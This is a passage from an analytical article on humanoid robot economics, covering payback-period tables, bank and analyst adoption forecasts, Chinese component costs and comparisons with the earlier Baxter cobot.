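The robot would pay for itself about six months before it wore out, and few buyers would accept that. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Payback |
|---|---|
| None | 55 months |
| Robot runs 95% of scheduled hours | 43 months |
| No supervision | 40 months |
| One worker for five robots | 86 months |
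| Worker costs $35 an hour | 34 months |
| Three shifts | 32 months |
| One shift | 200 months |
| Installed cost of $50,000 | 22 months |
| Robot works at a person's speed | 19 months |
| Installed cost of $20,000 | 8 months |
| $50,000 and a person's speed | 9 months |

The $100,000 robot would need to work at about 85 per cent of a person's speed to pay for itself in two years. At half speed, the installed cost would have to fall to about $53,000. On a single shift, the robot in the example would never recover its cost.

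At half speed, the saving disappears if one person can look after only two robots.

If JPMorgan's $100,000 refers to one robot, it is achievable in this example only under generous assumptions. A humanoid that matched a person's speed and ran all three shifts without stopping would save about $105,000 a year after subtracting its own cost. At half speed and 80 per cent uptime, a humanoid working three shifts would save about $18,000 a year. The figure is much easier to believe if it refers to a customer with ten robots.

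The answer is different for very cheap robots. Live in the Future, a technology website, divides a $20,000 price by 18,000 hours of use and gets $1.11 an hour. With the speed, uptime and supervision used above, replacing an hour of human work costs about $7.80 before maintenance, including $5 for the supervisor. That is still less than a third of a worker's wage. A $20,000 humanoid that could do a full job at half speed would be worth buying even for single-shift use. The sales figures suggest that such a robot does not exist yet, or that installing it costs far more than $20,000.

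### Which of the 2012 premises the forecasts need

The forecasts rely on the five premises of 2012 to different degrees. The entries in the table are judgements based on the prices, buyers and quantities that each forecaster expects.

| Forecast | Cheap | Safe near people | Precise enough | General-purpose | Wanted by small factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
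| Bank of America | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Roland Berger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| IDTechEx | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Counterpoint | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

IDTechEx's forecast makes the least demanding assumptions. It expects the average price of a humanoid to fall from about $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, but warns that lower prices will not guarantee adoption. It expects adoption mainly in car-making and logistics, where the work is repetitive and well organised, so a robot that could do a few tasks reliably would be enough. However, a specialised machine may do those tasks better.

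The Bank of America and Roland Berger forecasts depend on much more. A million humanoids a year would exceed the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide now install annually. To sell that many, makers would need humanoids to do jobs that no robot does today, in places full of people. A robot that needed weeks of preparation for each job would be too expensive for most of that work.

JPMorgan's argument is stronger than Rethink's because it doesn't rely on small factories, but the bank adds the assumption that the industry can make enough robots. It names hands, actuators, AI systems and factory capacity as bottlenecks, and says the hand largely determines whether a robot can do complicated work in a real plant.

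### The case that this time is different

The strongest new fact is that robots can learn skills from demonstrations, so they may cope with variation that would have defeated Baxter.

Because of China's supply chain, a new company today can buy much of what Rethink had to spend years developing. The materials for a typical humanoid cost about $46,000 in China and $131,000 in the United States, according to J.P. Morgan Private Bank, and China makes about 70 per cent of the world's actuators. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* explains that humanoids share many important parts with electric cars, which China already builds in large numbers.

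Bank of America expects the materials for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. According to Smart Analytics Global, the average humanoid sold in 2026 will bring in only about $26,700, which is less than either bank's estimate for materials alone. Most buyers must therefore be getting smaller and simpler machines than the ones in the banks' calculations, so the price cuts so far are poor evidence about the price of a robot that can do a warehouse job.

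American buyers may not get the Chinese price. The Trump administration has found that imported robots could threaten national security, which could lead to tariffs. JPMorgan thinks this would encourage American production, but tariffs would also push customers towards the supply chain where materials cost almost three times as much.

Investors have put in far more money than they did a decade ago. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion in a single round, about seven times what Rethink raised in total. More than 50 companies were building humanoids in January 2026, according to Bank of America. More money pays for training data and engineers, and gives companies longer to correct mistakes before they run out of time, as Rethink did. Some of the companies are already profitable, including Unitree, which earned 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in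 the first nine months of 2026, a margin of 21 per cent.

Lastly, JPMorgan and Bank of America both point to labour shortages, which can make even a slow robot worth having.

### The case that it is not

Cobot history shows a weakness in each of these differences. A shortage of workers did not make Ohio's small manufacturers buy robots, and China's price war did not start a cobot boom. Unitree is profitable, but its best market is education and research, as Baxter's was.

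More capital can also produce robots that nobody needs. Fortune describes massive state support for humanoid start-ups in China, where the government has made the technology a national goal. Some buyers may be buying robots because of that policy rather than to save money. Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85 per cent of demand in the first half of 2026, so a change in Chinese policy could affect most of the market.

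Revenue figures are a modest sign of industrial demand. Manufacturing and logistics brought in 23 per cent of humanoid revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, which is more than their share of shipments even in 2026. Factories are evidently paying more per robot than theme parks are, but companies will often pay a high price for a few robots to test.
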